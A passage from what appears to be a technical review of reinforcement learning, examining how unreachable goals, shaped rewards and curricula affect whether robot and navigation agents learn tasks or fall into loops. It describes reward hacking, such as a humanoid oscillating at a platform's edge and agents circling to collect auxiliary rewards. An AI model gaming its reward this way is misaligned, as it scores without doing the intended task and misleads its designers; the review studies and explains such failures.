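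About a third of the corrected agent's failures involved goal photographs of things like blank walls, which gave no clue to where they were taken. Such goals made up nearly 6% of the test set. A designer could sensibly remove similar goals from training, but this wouldn't stop the loop, because the agent was already reaching the goal area each time it went in to collect the turning reward.

### A humanoid robot at the edge of a platform

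*APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on the same climbing task. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot has to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 metres high, about 114% of its leg length. A reward for steady forward speed suits this task badly because the robot has to place its hands and one leg, shift its weight and bring up the rest of its body.

Their own reward compares the robot with its best progress so far in the episode. Let x_t measure progress at step t, and let

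x*_t = max(x₀, x₁, …, x_{t−1})

be the best value before that step. The reward is 0 if x_t is greater than x*_t and −1 otherwise. If the robot's successive positions are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, it escapes the penalty on reaching 2, 3 and 4 for the first time. It pays for stepping back to 2 and again for returning to 3, which only equals its record. A reward for beating the previous step would count that return as new progress.

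For climbing up, Wang and colleagues apply this rule separately to the height of the robot's lower body and to how far forward its centre of mass is. Each failure to set a new record subtracts 4 points from the reward. Both penalties stop once the robot is on the platform. The reward depends on the robot's history, so during training they also give the record to the critic, the network that estimates future reward.

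They then trained the robot with other rewards instead, keeping the other settings the same except in one run, which used weaker force penalties.

| Reward for climbing | What earns or loses points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Matching a forward speed of 0.5 to 1.0 metres per second | Stuck at the edge |
| Curiosity | Unfamiliar states, plus a reward on success | Failed to find the climb |
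| Distance | Being close to the target at every step | Failed to combine success with safe contact forces |
| Distance, with force penalties cut tenfold | Being close to the target at every step | Reached the top by violent whole-body jumps |
| Direction | Moving towards the target | Went back and forth at the edge |
| Increment | Getting further forward or higher than at the last step | Went back and forth at the edge |
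| Best so far | A loss at each step that sets no new record | Climbed in 98.8% of simulated trials |

With the Direction and Increment rewards, the robot repeatedly backed away abruptly and then advanced slowly. The Direction reward is the cosine of the angle between the robot's movement and the way to the target, so each step earns 1 for moving straight towards the target and −1 for moving straight away, regardless of speed. One quick step back and nine slow steps forward therefore earn 9 − 1 = 8 units. Unlike the bicycle's reward, this one penalizes moving away, but the penalty depends on the number of steps rather than the distance, so a robot that retreats quickly loses very little reward. Wang and colleagues say they also penalized very slow movement, which would limit how slowly the robot could advance.

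The paper describes the Increment reward in two ways. The main text defines it as the previous distance to the goal minus the current one, but the formula in the appendix gives a fixed bonus for any step that improves on the last. Without discounting, true differences in distance would sum to zero over a loop, as differences in a potential do, whereas the robot would collect a fixed bonus again for each slow advance. The robot's behaviour fits the fixed bonus.

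The formula in the appendix also stops the bonus once the robot reaches its goal. The forward part alone is worth 4 points per step. In an episode of 350 steps, a robot that advances at every step and completes the climb in 100 steps earns 400 points from it, while one that advances on nine steps out of ten for the whole episode earns 1,260. A separate reward for holding the right posture on the platform in the final second narrows the gap. Wang and colleagues call the back-and-forth motion a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy don't improve it. On these figures, though, it could well earn more than climbing, in which case more practice at climbing wouldn't make climbing the better option.

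The best-so-far reward reverses this incentive, because reaching the platform ends a series of losses instead of a series of gains. A robot that went back and forth at the edge would seldom set a new record for either height or forward position, so it would lose 8 points on nearly every step. A robot that set both records at every step until it was up would lose nothing. The robot could also avoid losses by creeping forward and upward by tiny amounts for the whole episode, but this would be no better than climbing promptly, and it would miss the posture reward, which is available only after the climb.

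The reward doesn't depend on how much the robot improves, so it gives the robot no incentive to rush. In a recording of a real climb, the robot briefly stopped moving its torso forward while it lifted its leading leg onto the platform. Such a pause loses points but helps the robot avoid heavy impacts. On the real robot, the climbing policy succeeded in 44 of 45 attempts. Wang and colleagues did not run the jumping policy on hardware because its contact forces were too dangerous.

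The platforms were between 0.55 and 0.85 metres high in training, and the best-so-far policy climbed nearly every platform in simulated tests over the same range. Almost all the training goals were therefore reachable for this robot. It still went back and forth when the Direction or Increment reward made that worthwhile, which bears on the claim that reachable goals remove the hack. Starting on lower platforms might have helped the robot discover climbing, but Wang and colleagues did not test that in this comparison.

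### Spinning to avoid collisions

*Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (Morad, Mecca and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that had to find a named object, such as a football or a vase, using a camera. Agents in many simulators exploit the way collisions work by driving into a wall at an angle and sliding along it, which can take them round the edge of a whole building. Morad and colleagues wanted policies that would transfer to real robots, so they ended the episode with a negative reward at any collision.

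Without an extra reward for exploring, the agent learned to spin in place, which avoided collisions, and had difficulty learning anything else. In the reported settings, the agent gained 1 point for finding the object and 0.002 for each forward move, and lost 0.25 for a collision. Excluding any exploration reward, it needed 125 forward moves to make up for one collision. Spinning earned nothing, so if we ignore the small movement reward and assume that every attempt to find the object ended in either success or a collision, trying was better than spinning on average only if it succeeded more than one time in five.

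Reward stays near zero while the agent spins, so this is a failure to learn rather than reward hacking. The agent resembles the weak robot in the theory section, whose best option is to quit.

To fix this, Morad and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a position some distance from everywhere it had already been in the episode. The agent can't earn this reward by spinning or by repeatedly driving round the same circle, because it is rewarded only once for each area. The best-so-far reward for the humanoid similarly uses a record of past progress and gives no credit for repeating it.

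Choosing easier goals might also have helped. An agent with an object straight ahead could pass the one-in-five threshold early and then learn to reach harder goals. Removing only the unreachable goals would help less, because an untrained agent also fails at most reachable ones. Morad and colleagues used a curriculum that picks tasks based on the agent's current ability, but they credit the exploration reward, not the curriculum, with preventing the spin.

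### Repairs to the reward and repairs to the goals

The documented repairs for the image-navigation agent, the humanoid and the spinning agent changed the reward. The LapGridWorld repair restricted the agent's actions. OpenAI only proposed remedies for the boat, and the two accounts of the bicycle don't say how its designers fixed the problem. None of the documented repairs worked by restricting goals.

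There is no known first-hand report of an agent that spun for a speed reward and stopped once its designers removed the unreachable goals, though such a case may have gone unpublished. The closest example here is the small reward for distance travelled that Morad and colleagues used. With their discount factor of 0.99, driving in circles forever would have been worth at most 0.2 points, compared with 1 for finding the object. They don't report any circling.

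These reports show that agents do fall into such loops, even when their goals are reachable. They can't show how often, because researchers tend to describe a striking failure without counting the training runs in which it didn't happen. Many reports also don't isolate the change that fixed the problem. Yadav et al. and Wang et al. come closest, since they compared rewards on the same navigation or climbing task. Their results show that a better reward was enough, but not whether different goals could also have worked, because neither group tested different goals while keeping the faulty reward.

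## Simulation experiments that remove unreachable goals

To remove unreachable goals, a designer first has to identify them. Researchers have done this in simulation by calculating which goals the scene allows, by reusing states the agent has already visited, by learning from the agent's failures, and by checking and repairing each task before training on it. These methods often raise success rates. It is less clear whether they prevent reward hacking, because most of the experiments offered no reward that an agent could collect without reaching its goal.

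### Calculating which goals are possible

A program can use a floor plan of the office to compute the shortest drivable route from the start to each candidate target, then discard every target with no route or a route too long for the episode. If the robot can drive 50 metres in an episode, this removes a target inside a wall and a target 60 metres away.

Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019), in *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, used a similar method for a simulated robot arm. They drew random joint angles, calculated where the arm's tip would be at those angles, and made that point the goal. This ensured that at least one posture reached each goal, which might not have been true of points drawn directly from the space around the arm.

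The calculation is harder when objects have to touch and balance. Toussaint, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Sampling to Guide Universal Manipulation RL*, trained simulated robots to move a ball to any position where it could rest, including positions where the robot itself props it up. Their program generates goals as follows:

1. Pick one, two or three surfaces at random to support the ball.
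2. Draw a random arrangement s̄ of robot and ball, ignoring physics.
3. Search for the arrangement s that minimizes ½‖s − s̄‖², the squared distance from s̄, subject to some conditions. No objects may overlap, the ball must touch the chosen surfaces, the contact forces must respect friction, and together they must hold the ball's weight.
4. Keep s if the search succeeds. Otherwise start again.

The search succeeded in 58.7% of attempts when the robot was a simple sphere and in 17.9% when it was a Panda robot arm. Collecting 10,000 arrangements took about three minutes for the sphere and an hour for the arm.

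The robots earned 1 point when the ball came within 1 centimetre of its goal and nothing otherwise. Every policy, including the baseline, trained on goals from this feasible set, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of removing infeasible ones. The policies differed in where their episodes began. The baseline started from random feasible arrangements, while the best method for the sphere robot started near the goal and moved the starting points further away during training. That method succeeded on 83.1% of random goals, against 40.1% for the baseline, whose runs varied widely. Feasible goals alone were not enough for the arm to learn the task, since its baseline succeeded only 0.1% of the time. The best method for the arm, which started episodes along motions found by a separate optimizer, reached 5.1%.

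The solver also accepted some goals that were physically possible but that the robot couldn't reach. Most of the sphere robot's failures involved balancing the ball on top of itself in open space. The forces balance in that position, but it is unstable, and Toussaint and colleagues judged it to be beyond their controller's ability.

Finding a complete motion from start to goal is a stronger test of reachability. The optimizer searched for one-second motions between 100,000 random pairs of arrangements for the arm and found one for 6.9% of the pairs. Those goals are reachable, at least in the simulator, while the rest may or may not be. The trained policy succeeded 61.2% of the time on starts and goals taken from these motions. Some of the gap between 61.2% and 5.1% may come from unreachable pairs, but many of the starts along a motion were also closer to their goals.

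### Reusing states the agent has visited

If an agent has reached a state, some policy can reach it, so a designer can take goals from the agent's own history without a map or a solver. This idea goes back to Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). Their algorithm relabels failed attempts:

1. Choose a goal g and run an episode.
2. Store every step together with g and the reward it earned.
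3. Pick a state that the agent reached in the episode, such as the last one, and call it g′.
4. Store every step again with g′ in place of g, and recalculate the rewards.
5. Train on a random sample of the stored steps.

Suppose the office robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the corridor. The algorithm stores that episode once as a failure to reach the kitchen and once as a success in reaching the corridor. This works because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not what those actions do. The learning method must be able to use actions chosen for a different goal.

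Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated relabelling on a puzzle with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent loses a point per step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random will almost never succeed. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. The improvement comes from making sure that at least half of the replayed episodes contain a success. It can't come from removing impossible goals, because every pattern is reachable in at most n flips.

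Researchers also trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. Without relabelling, the learning algorithm couldn't solve any of these tasks.

Relabelling adds reachable goals but doesn't remove the original ones. The agent still pursues them, and its failed attempts stay in its memory. A stricter version would also draw the goal in step 1 from visited states. New goals could then come only from exploration, so the target round the corner would be missing until the robot happened to turn the corner.

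The method matters for reward hacking mainly because it can make auxiliary rewards unnecessary. In the experiments, relabelling worked better with a sparse reward than with a shaped one. A designer who drops the speed reward removes the robot's incentive to circle. This may not carry over to other tasks, since Lewis and colleagues also used relabelling and their arm learned better with auxiliary rewards.

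### Learning which goals to avoid

The molecule generator in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* assembles molecules from fragments and scores them on several objectives, such as resemblance to known drugs and predicted binding to a target. A goal is a direction in the space of scores, which means a particular balance between objectives. The model earns the sum of the scores if the molecule lies within about 11 degrees of that direction, and zero otherwise. No one knows in advance which balances are chemically possible, so a table keeps track of them:

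1. List directions that cover the space of scores.
2. For the first quarter of training, choose among them uniformly. For each finished molecule, record which direction it lies closest to.
3. After that, give a weight of 1 to each direction that is still untried or that has had a molecule land nearest to it. Give the others a weight of 0.1. Choose directions in proportion to their weights, and keep updating the record.
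4. After three quarters of training, freeze the weights so that the model can adapt to a fixed goal distribution.

If half the directions are impossible, the low weight cuts their share of training from 50% to about 9%. Possible directions that the model hasn't yet hit also get the low weight, but a molecule generated for another goal can land there and restore the full weight.

With two objectives, few directions were infeasible and the table made little difference. With three or four, the share of molecules that met their goal jumped as soon as the weights took effect. Part of that jump would be expected even if the model had learned nothing new, because it was given fewer impossible goals. But accuracy kept rising afterwards, and the molecules covered the best available trade-offs more fully and evenly, which suggests that spending less training on impossible goals did improve learning.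 The table needs an entry for every direction, so its size grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, replaced the table with a classifier. Their agents learn from a fixed record of past attempts and never act during training. To teach such an agent more than the record shows directly, designers pair recorded steps with random goals from elsewhere in the record. Many of these pairs are impossible, as when a step in one wing of a building comes with a target in a wing that has no connecting door. The classifier reduces their influence:

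1. Pair each recorded step with a goal that the robot reached later in the same attempt. These pairs are known to be reachable.
2. Pair each step with a random goal. These pairs are an unlabelled mixture of reachable and unreachable.
3. Fit a curve C that turns the agent's value estimate for a pair into a reachability score between 0 and 1. The agent loses a point per step, so a very low value suggests that the goal is far away or out of reach.
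4. Weight each random pair by exp(C) divided by the average of exp(C), and update the agent with those weights. Then repeat from step 1.

The exponential keeps every weight above zero, so an error in the value estimate can't exclude a reachable goal. But it also makes the filter weak, because exp(C) only ranges from 1 to about 2.72, which leaves an unreachable pair with at least 37% of the weight of a reachable one. If half the pairs are unreachable, even a perfect classifier only reduces their share of the total weight to about 27%.

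Yang and Pajarinen used weights to remove unreachable goals in six simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand, running each learning method ten times. When half of the recorded attempts came from an expert, the TD3BC method's score rose with the weights from 32.8 to 49.4 for rotating a block about one axis and from 28.2 to 34.2 for pushing an object. The pushing score of another method, MCQ, barely changed, from 38.0 to 38.1. When only a tenth of the attempts came from an expert, TD3BC's pushing score rose from 4.6 to 28.3, but its block score stayed at about 18. For a third method on the block task, the paper gives two different scores with the weights, 28.7 and 35.6. Only the second is better than the score without them, 28.8.

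This is a fairly direct test of reducing the influence of unreachable goals, because the learning method and the data stay the same. However, the weights also reduce the influence of distant but reachable goals, so some of the gains may come from that.

### Checking and repairing generated tasks

Language models can write large numbers of training tasks for simulated robots, but many of the tasks turn out to be impossible. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FATE*, built a program that tries to fix such tasks instead of deleting them:

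1. Generate an instruction, a scene, and settings for the robot's planning and learning software.
2. Have a model that can interpret images check whether the objects are within reach, suit the instruction and fit the robot. If not, move, resize or replace an object, or loosen the instruction, and check again.
3. Run the task in simulation. If the robot fails, change its settings or the scene and return to step 2.
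4. Keep the task once the robot succeeds, or give up after a fixed number of rounds.

In a task about heating food in a microwave, the program replaced a raw egg with a prepared meal and later resized an object that wouldn't fit through the opening.

Without checks, 12.6% of the generated tasks were feasible. Checking only the scene raised this to 65.4%, and the full procedure raised it to 92.1%. By comparison, 29.8% of the tasks from GenSim-V2, an earlier generator, were feasible. The program repaired 298 of the 333 failures it detected. According to human labels, 90% of the problems it flagged were real, and it caught 87% of all real problems.

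Wei and colleagues count a task as feasible when the robot's software succeeds at it in simulation. This is closer to a test of what the software can currently do than of whether the goal is reachable. Repairing a task can also change what the robot learns, since a robot that can put a small dish in a microwave may still fail with the original dish. The main results don't show how much the repaired tasks differ from the original instructions.

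One permitted repair is to add an auxiliary reward when learning stalls. The program's initial auxiliary rewards are potential-based, but the description of this repair doesn't require the new reward to be. If it isn't, a repair that makes a task feasible could also make circling worthwhile.

### Whether a hack needs an auxiliary reward

None of these studies compares the reward an agent earns with how well it does the intended task, so none measures reward hacking. In the ball and bit-flipping experiments, the reward depends only on success, so the two can differ only if the success check is faulty. Reward hacking is possible with the molecule generator, because a trained model predicts one of its scores and might overrate some molecules. Removing infeasible directions wouldn't prevent the model from overrating them.

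The office robot's rewards are consistent with the remark in *Effective Reward Specification* that samples from infeasible goals are "not harmful in themselves". Without a speed reward, the robot earns nothing by circling, so driving towards the target is better as long as at least one target is reachable.

An experiment with the molecule generator gives some evidence that impossible goals do little damage to performance on the possible ones. The researchers blocked parts of the score space by setting the reward there to zero, in six different patterns, while still drawing goals uniformly from all directions. The correlation between the requested balance and the resulting scores was 0.967 with nothing blocked and between 0.915 and 0.953 with the blocks. The test was lenient because the researchers discarded molecules that missed their goal before scoring the rest. Some directions may also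 have stayed partly reachable, since a block can cover the high scores and leave lower ones.

An agent can also repeat a loop that earns it no reward. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained agents on an open 8 × 8 grid, with a reward only for reaching the goal. The longest trip takes 14 moves and the agents had 16, so every goal was reachable. The trained policies reached their goals only 44% of the time on average, and between 26% and 67% in individual runs. In failed attempts they stood still or repeated a loop. Because this earned them nothing, it was a failure to learn, like that of the agent that spun to avoid collisions.

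Impossible goals can do harm in other ways, even without an auxiliary reward. Learning methods such as TD3BC partly imitate the recorded actions. If a robot turned left in the recorded data and training pairs that step with an unrelated goal, the robot learns to turn left even though this doesn't help it reach that goal. A penalty for each step can also make quitting the best option, as in the navigation task of Yokoyama and colleagues. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided this by using fixed-length episodes.

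An impossible constraint does more harm when training keeps increasing the penalty for violating it. In another experiment from *Effective Reward Specification*, an agent had to navigate a game arena without ever touching the ground. The training method increased the penalty's weight for as long as the agent broke this rule. The weight grew without limit, the agent's reward estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. Limiting the penalty's weight relative to the other weights prevented this.

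In the same arena, agents given five rules that they could satisfy together obeyed all five but gave up on navigating. They navigated successfully only after the researchers added a requirement to reach the target in 99% of episodes.

### What narrower goals cost

Removing goals from a test can also make its success rate misleading. When Toussaint and colleagues left out the balancing goals, the sphere robot's success rate rose from 83.1% to 99.0% with no change to the policy. A fair comparison between two ways of choosing training goals has to test both policies on the same goals.

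Lewis and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks have this problem. In a "Reacher" task, an arm has to move its tip to a given point, and common versions draw those points from a box above a table. To see how much the box matters, they kept the algorithm and its settings fixed and changed only the region that supplied the goals, along with the arm's starting posture. An attempt succeeded if the tip came within 10 centimetres of the goal in 100 steps. These are the approximate success rates with three or six moving joints, after 20,000 training episodes:

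| Region that supplied the goals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everywhere the arm can reach | 40% |
| Anywhere below a height of 0.4 metres | 20% |
| A box 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 metres that includes the arm's base | 20% |
| A box 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4 metres, half a metre from the base | Nearly 100% |

The last region most resembles the usual benchmarks. The arm mastered it within about 1,000 episodes in nine of ten runs, so a near-perfect benchmark score is weak evidence that an algorithm can control the arm throughout its reach. The result comes from a single learning algorithm, and the arm started in a different posture when goals came from its whole reach.

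Every goal in all four regions was reachable. The drawback therefore comes from narrowing the goals further than reachability requires, and removing only unreachable goals would avoid it. But a filter that relies on past success can easily remove difficult goals too. Narrowing the region didn't reliably make the task easier either, since two of the smaller regions halved the success rate.

The reward in this experiment may also have discouraged the arm from reaching some reachable goals. At each step it subtracted the distance to the goal in metres and the sum of the squares of the joint angles commanded by the policy, and it added 100 points on arrival. Suppose a goal requires three joints at right angles and the arm takes 25 steps to reach it. With the experiment's discount of 0.98 and angles in radians, the angle penalty totals about 147 points and the bonus is worth about 62. An arm that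 keeps all its joints at zero, a metre from the goal, loses only about 43 points over the whole episode. Staying put would then score higher than reaching the goal. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing large angles is open to question for this kind of control. They report success rates but not rewards, so it isn't clear whether any of the failures came from this.

### Unreachable goals after training

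A user can give a trained robot an impossible target even if its designer removed all such targets from training. Dash uses the standard result that, in a world with finitely many states and no chance events, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state must eventually return to a state it has visited. It then repeats the same loop forever or stands still. An unreachable goal can't be in that loop, so such a robot will circle or stall whatever reward it trained on. Circling after training therefore isn't evidence of reward hacking by itself.

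Training affects which loop the robot ends up in. If the office robot trained only on reachable targets, it may keep pushing against a wall that has the target behind it. If it trained with a speed reward and many blocked targets, it may circle in the open instead. None of the experiments above tested a policy on unreachable goals that had been left out of its training. The test goals for the ball and the arm came from the same feasible sets as the training goals, and the molecule generator's came from the frozen table, which seldom picks a direction it has marked down.

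The molecule generator did encounter impossible directions during training, and it responded to them almost at random. A chemist can discard the resulting molecules, but nobody can undo a robot's collision with a wall. A designer could repeat the reachability check before each journey and reject targets that fail it. The checks are sometimes wrong, though. The solver for the ball accepted balancing positions that the robot couldn't achieve, and Yang and Pajarinen deliberately let their classifier err towards classifying goals as reachable.

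The designer could also keep some unreachable targets in training and reward the robot for stopping when it is given one. Like removing them, this requires the designer to know which training targets are unreachable.

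## Simulation experiments that match goals to the agent's current ability

An untrained robot may never get to a target around a corner even though the target is reachable, so removing unreachable goals doesn't solve this problem. A curriculum might help because it changes the training goals or starting positions as the robot improves. It could reduce reward hacking by making success likely enough that the robot gets more reward on average by heading for the target than by circling. It could also let the designer drop the speed reward, and most of the experiments left it out.

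### Why a robot may learn nothing from a reachable goal

Many learning algorithms compare each attempt with the policy's average score from the same start, then make the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for arriving and nothing otherwise. If it never arrives or always arrives, every attempt's score equals the average. *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* (Florensa, 2017) points out that in both cases the attempts contribute nothing to the update.

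If the robot reaches the goal with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the robot succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds once in ten attempts, and about 0.01 at once in a hundred. The robot can still learn from a goal it rarely reaches, but slowly.

A speed reward changes this, because attempts that all miss the target still earn different speed rewards. The robot then learns to drive fast but nothing about reaching the target.

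### Generating goals of intermediate difficulty

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a curriculum that keeps success rates away from both extremes. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, had to reach any requested point in a U-shaped maze. It earned 1 point for coming within half a metre of the goal, which also ended the episode. A neural network called the generator proposed the goals:

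1. Run the untrained policy, record the positions it reaches, and train the generator to propose similar ones.
2. Draw 200 goals from the generator and 100 from a stored list of earlier goals, so that the policy doesn't lose skills it has already learned.
3. Train the policy on these goals.
4. For each goal, calculate the share of attempts that succeeded.
5. Label the goal suitable if that share lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
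6. Train a second network to tell suitable goals from the rest, and train the generator to propose goals that the second network accepts. Return to step 2.

The ant learned much faster this way than with goals drawn uniformly from the whole space, even though only about 20% of the generated goals were suitably difficult at any time. In another maze, with several routes and a simpler agent, average success over all reachable goals rose from about 1% to 98% in 100 rounds. The uniform goals included some that no policy could reach and others that were reachable but still too hard for the agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much each kind slowed learning.

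Florensa and colleagues also tried sampling goals uniformly, with an auxiliary reward that subtracted the distance to the goal at every step. The ant learned to stand still. Reaching the goal would have been better because it would have ended the losses, but training got stuck on standing still.

The same distance reward worked perfectly in a task where a point could move only within a narrow part of a larger space. In the six-dimensional version, only about one random goal in 4,300 was reachable. Agents trained on uniformly sampled goals with a sparse reward did badly as the number of dimensions grew. With the distance reward, they mastered the reachable goals, even though most of their training goals were unreachable and they had an auxiliary reward. The best policy was always to head straight for the goal, so training on unreachable goals also taught them how to get to reachable ones.

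### Working backwards from the goal

A designer can also make a task easier by starting the agent near the goal, then spreading the starting points outwards. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes this as the opposite of generating goals that spread outwards from the start.

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* to train a simulated arm to fit a ring over a peg 15 centimetres tall and slide it to the bottom. When the reward depended on the distance from the ring's centre to the bottom of the peg, the arm learned to put the ring beside the peg. Florensa describes a policy that "smashes the ring against the peg".

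The arm may be stuck rather than hacking its reward. Suppose it loses a point per centimetre of distance from the target at each step. If it holds the ring beside the peg, 5 centimetres from the target, it loses 2,500 points over an episode of 500 steps. If it instead takes 50 steps to lift the ring over the top and lower it, at an average distance of 12 centimetres, it loses only 600 points and the episode ends. The reward in this example already favours the intended behaviour, but the arm has to move away from the target first. A curriculum suits this kind of failure because the arm only has to discover the better policy.

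The reverse curriculum works as follows:

1. Place the ring at the bottom of the peg.
2. Apply random actions for 50 steps at a time, record the states that result, and choose 200 of them as new starts.
3. Add 100 starts from earlier rounds, and train the arm with a reward only for success.
4. Keep the starts from which the arm succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. Return to step 2, applying the random actions from those starts.

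The random actions ensure that every new start is physically possible, whereas small random changes to the arm's joint angles could put the arm inside another object.

Without the curriculum, the arm started from random positions around the peg throughout training and succeeded in about 10% of tests. It succeeded in about 2% on a similar task, inserting and turning a key. It succeeded only from starts very close to the goal, and the ring was already on the peg in about 14% of the sampled ring starts. With the curriculum, the arm learned to succeed from many distant starts in both tasks. Florensa and colleagues then removed the success bounds and applied random actions from all the previous starts. The arm learned more slowly but still did better than without a curriculum, so part of the benefit came from working outwards.

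The paper does not measure reward hacking. It describes the ring beside the peg and shows it on video, but doesn't compare the reward for that position with the reward for fitting the ring. The curriculum prevented the bad behaviour by letting the arm learn from the sparse reward, without the distance reward.

In an appendix, Florensa and colleagues come closer to testing whether better training tasks can make up for a poor reward. They kept the curriculum and added a penalty for distance to the goal. This barely affected performance on the ring task but made it considerably worse on the key task. They explain that distance is a poor guide from far-away starts and leads the policy to a worse local optimum. Because they added the penalty to the success reward, the combined reward may differ from the one that left the ring beside the peg.

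### When a reverse curriculum can't reach the start

Florensa and colleagues assume that the simulator can put the robot in any state, that the designer can supply one state in which the task is complete, and that random actions can lead from that state to every relevant start and back. The last assumption fails if the office robot's target is in a room with a one-way door. The robot can drive in from the corridor, but random driving from the target will never take it back out, so the curriculum will never include a start in the corridor and the robot won't practise driving in from there.

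Random actions can also miss a starting state that they could reach in principle. They are likely to miss difficult states, according to *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019), whose method instead takes starting states from recorded demonstrations of the task.

Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Voronoi-Biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem on a different ring task, in which an arm had to move a ring from the bottom of one peg to the bottom of another. With the 2017 reverse curriculum, success stayed below about 35%. The starts spread into the empty space above the pegs instead of towards the peg where the task began. Pfammatter and colleagues therefore expanded a set of starts backwards from the goal and a set of goals forwards from the real start, and steered the two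 sets towards each other. Their arm passed 95% success in about 150 training rounds, with the reward still sparse. The method still needs a simulator that can be set to any state and a known state that achieves the goal.

### Goals that are hard at first but learnable

The bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 measure what an agent can do straight away. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, measures what it can do after some practice. His agent plays H episodes in a row with the same goal and remembers what happened in earlier ones. Nobody tells it the goal, so it has to work this out from the reward. If p_j is its chance of success in episode j, the difficulty of goal g is

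d(g) = 1 − (p_{H−K+1} + … + p_H) / K,

which counts only the last K episodes. Suppose the agent gets 30 episodes, almost always fails in the first 20, and succeeds 80% of the time in the last 10. With K = 10 the difficulty is 0.2, whereas a measure based on the first episode would put it close to 1 and reject the goal.

The agent also supplies its own goals. A separate search policy explores the environment, and the states it visits become candidate goals, so every candidate is reachable. A third network predicts the difficulty of each candidate, and the program picks one at random from those with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. Pappalardo tested the trained agents on new tasks in small grid worlds. Within 20 episodes, they reached more than twice as many goals as agents that acted at random or had trained with DIAYN, an earlier method for learning varied skills without a reward.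 Measuring difficulty after practice helped more on the harder sets of tasks. Even so, on two of the three sets, the agents earned nothing on 60% of the tasks.

### Asking a language model which goals are feasible

An agent's record doesn't show which of its unsolved goals it could soon learn. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, used a language model to help identify them. They wrote 256 goals for Craftax, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. For each goal, before training began, the model listed the goals that an agent would normally master before direct practice on that goal became useful. It also gave each goal in the list a weight, with the weights in each list adding up to 1.

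During training, a goal's feasibility score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the agent's current success rate on the corresponding goal. Suppose the goal is to have 64 pieces of wood, and the model gives a weight of 0.7 to having 32 pieces and 0.3 to having 16. If the agent achieves those goals 50% and 90% of the time, the score is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. The model can also judge a goal feasible from scratch, which gives the goal a score before the agent has learned anything. The score estimates whether the agent is ready to practise a goal, a narrower question than whether any policy could achieve it.

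The language model also judged which goals would make others easier to learn. The curriculum combined both kinds of judgment with measurements of recent progress. These are the average success rates on three target goals after about 1.5 billion steps:

| Target | Recent progress alone | With the language model's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Have 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
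| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the judgments sped up learning but didn't change final performance much. Agents that practised only the target scored zero on all four. Most of the improvement came from the judgments about which goals help with others. Without these judgments, no agent learned the wood or furnace goals. The feasibility scores sometimes sped up learning but delayed it on the furnace goal. Results varied widely between the five training runs.

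The agent received 1 point for achieving any goal and nothing otherwise, so this study doesn't show whether the curriculum would prevent an agent from exploiting an auxiliary reward.

### Training levels that reward a difference in skill

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a program, the level builder, to place the start, the goal and the obstacles in a grid. If the builder's reward is simply the agent's failure, it can wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, called the antagonist, and rewards the builder with

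regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return,

where the protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train. Suppose arriving earns up to 1 point, with less for a slow arrival:

| Level | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Short maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
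| Short maze that both solve | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A builder rewarded for the protagonist's failures would earn the same reward for any of the top three levels. If it is rewarded for regret instead, it earns nothing for the walled-off goal and the most for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist can solve that maze, the builder has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes that weren't used in training. On one called Labyrinth, PAIRED protagonists succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose builder was rewarded for their failures and 0% for agents trained on random levels. On another, called Maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

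The antagonist only approximates the best possible policy, so the builder gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet, just as it gets none for a maze with a walled-off goal. Training several competing policies together may also never converge.

An auxiliary reward creates a more serious problem, because an agent can then score without reaching the goal. In the office robot example with a target behind a wall, an antagonist that circles scores 100 points and a protagonist that drives into the wall scores 20. The regret is 80, so the builder is rewarded for an impossible target, and the protagonist can close the gap only by learning to circle.

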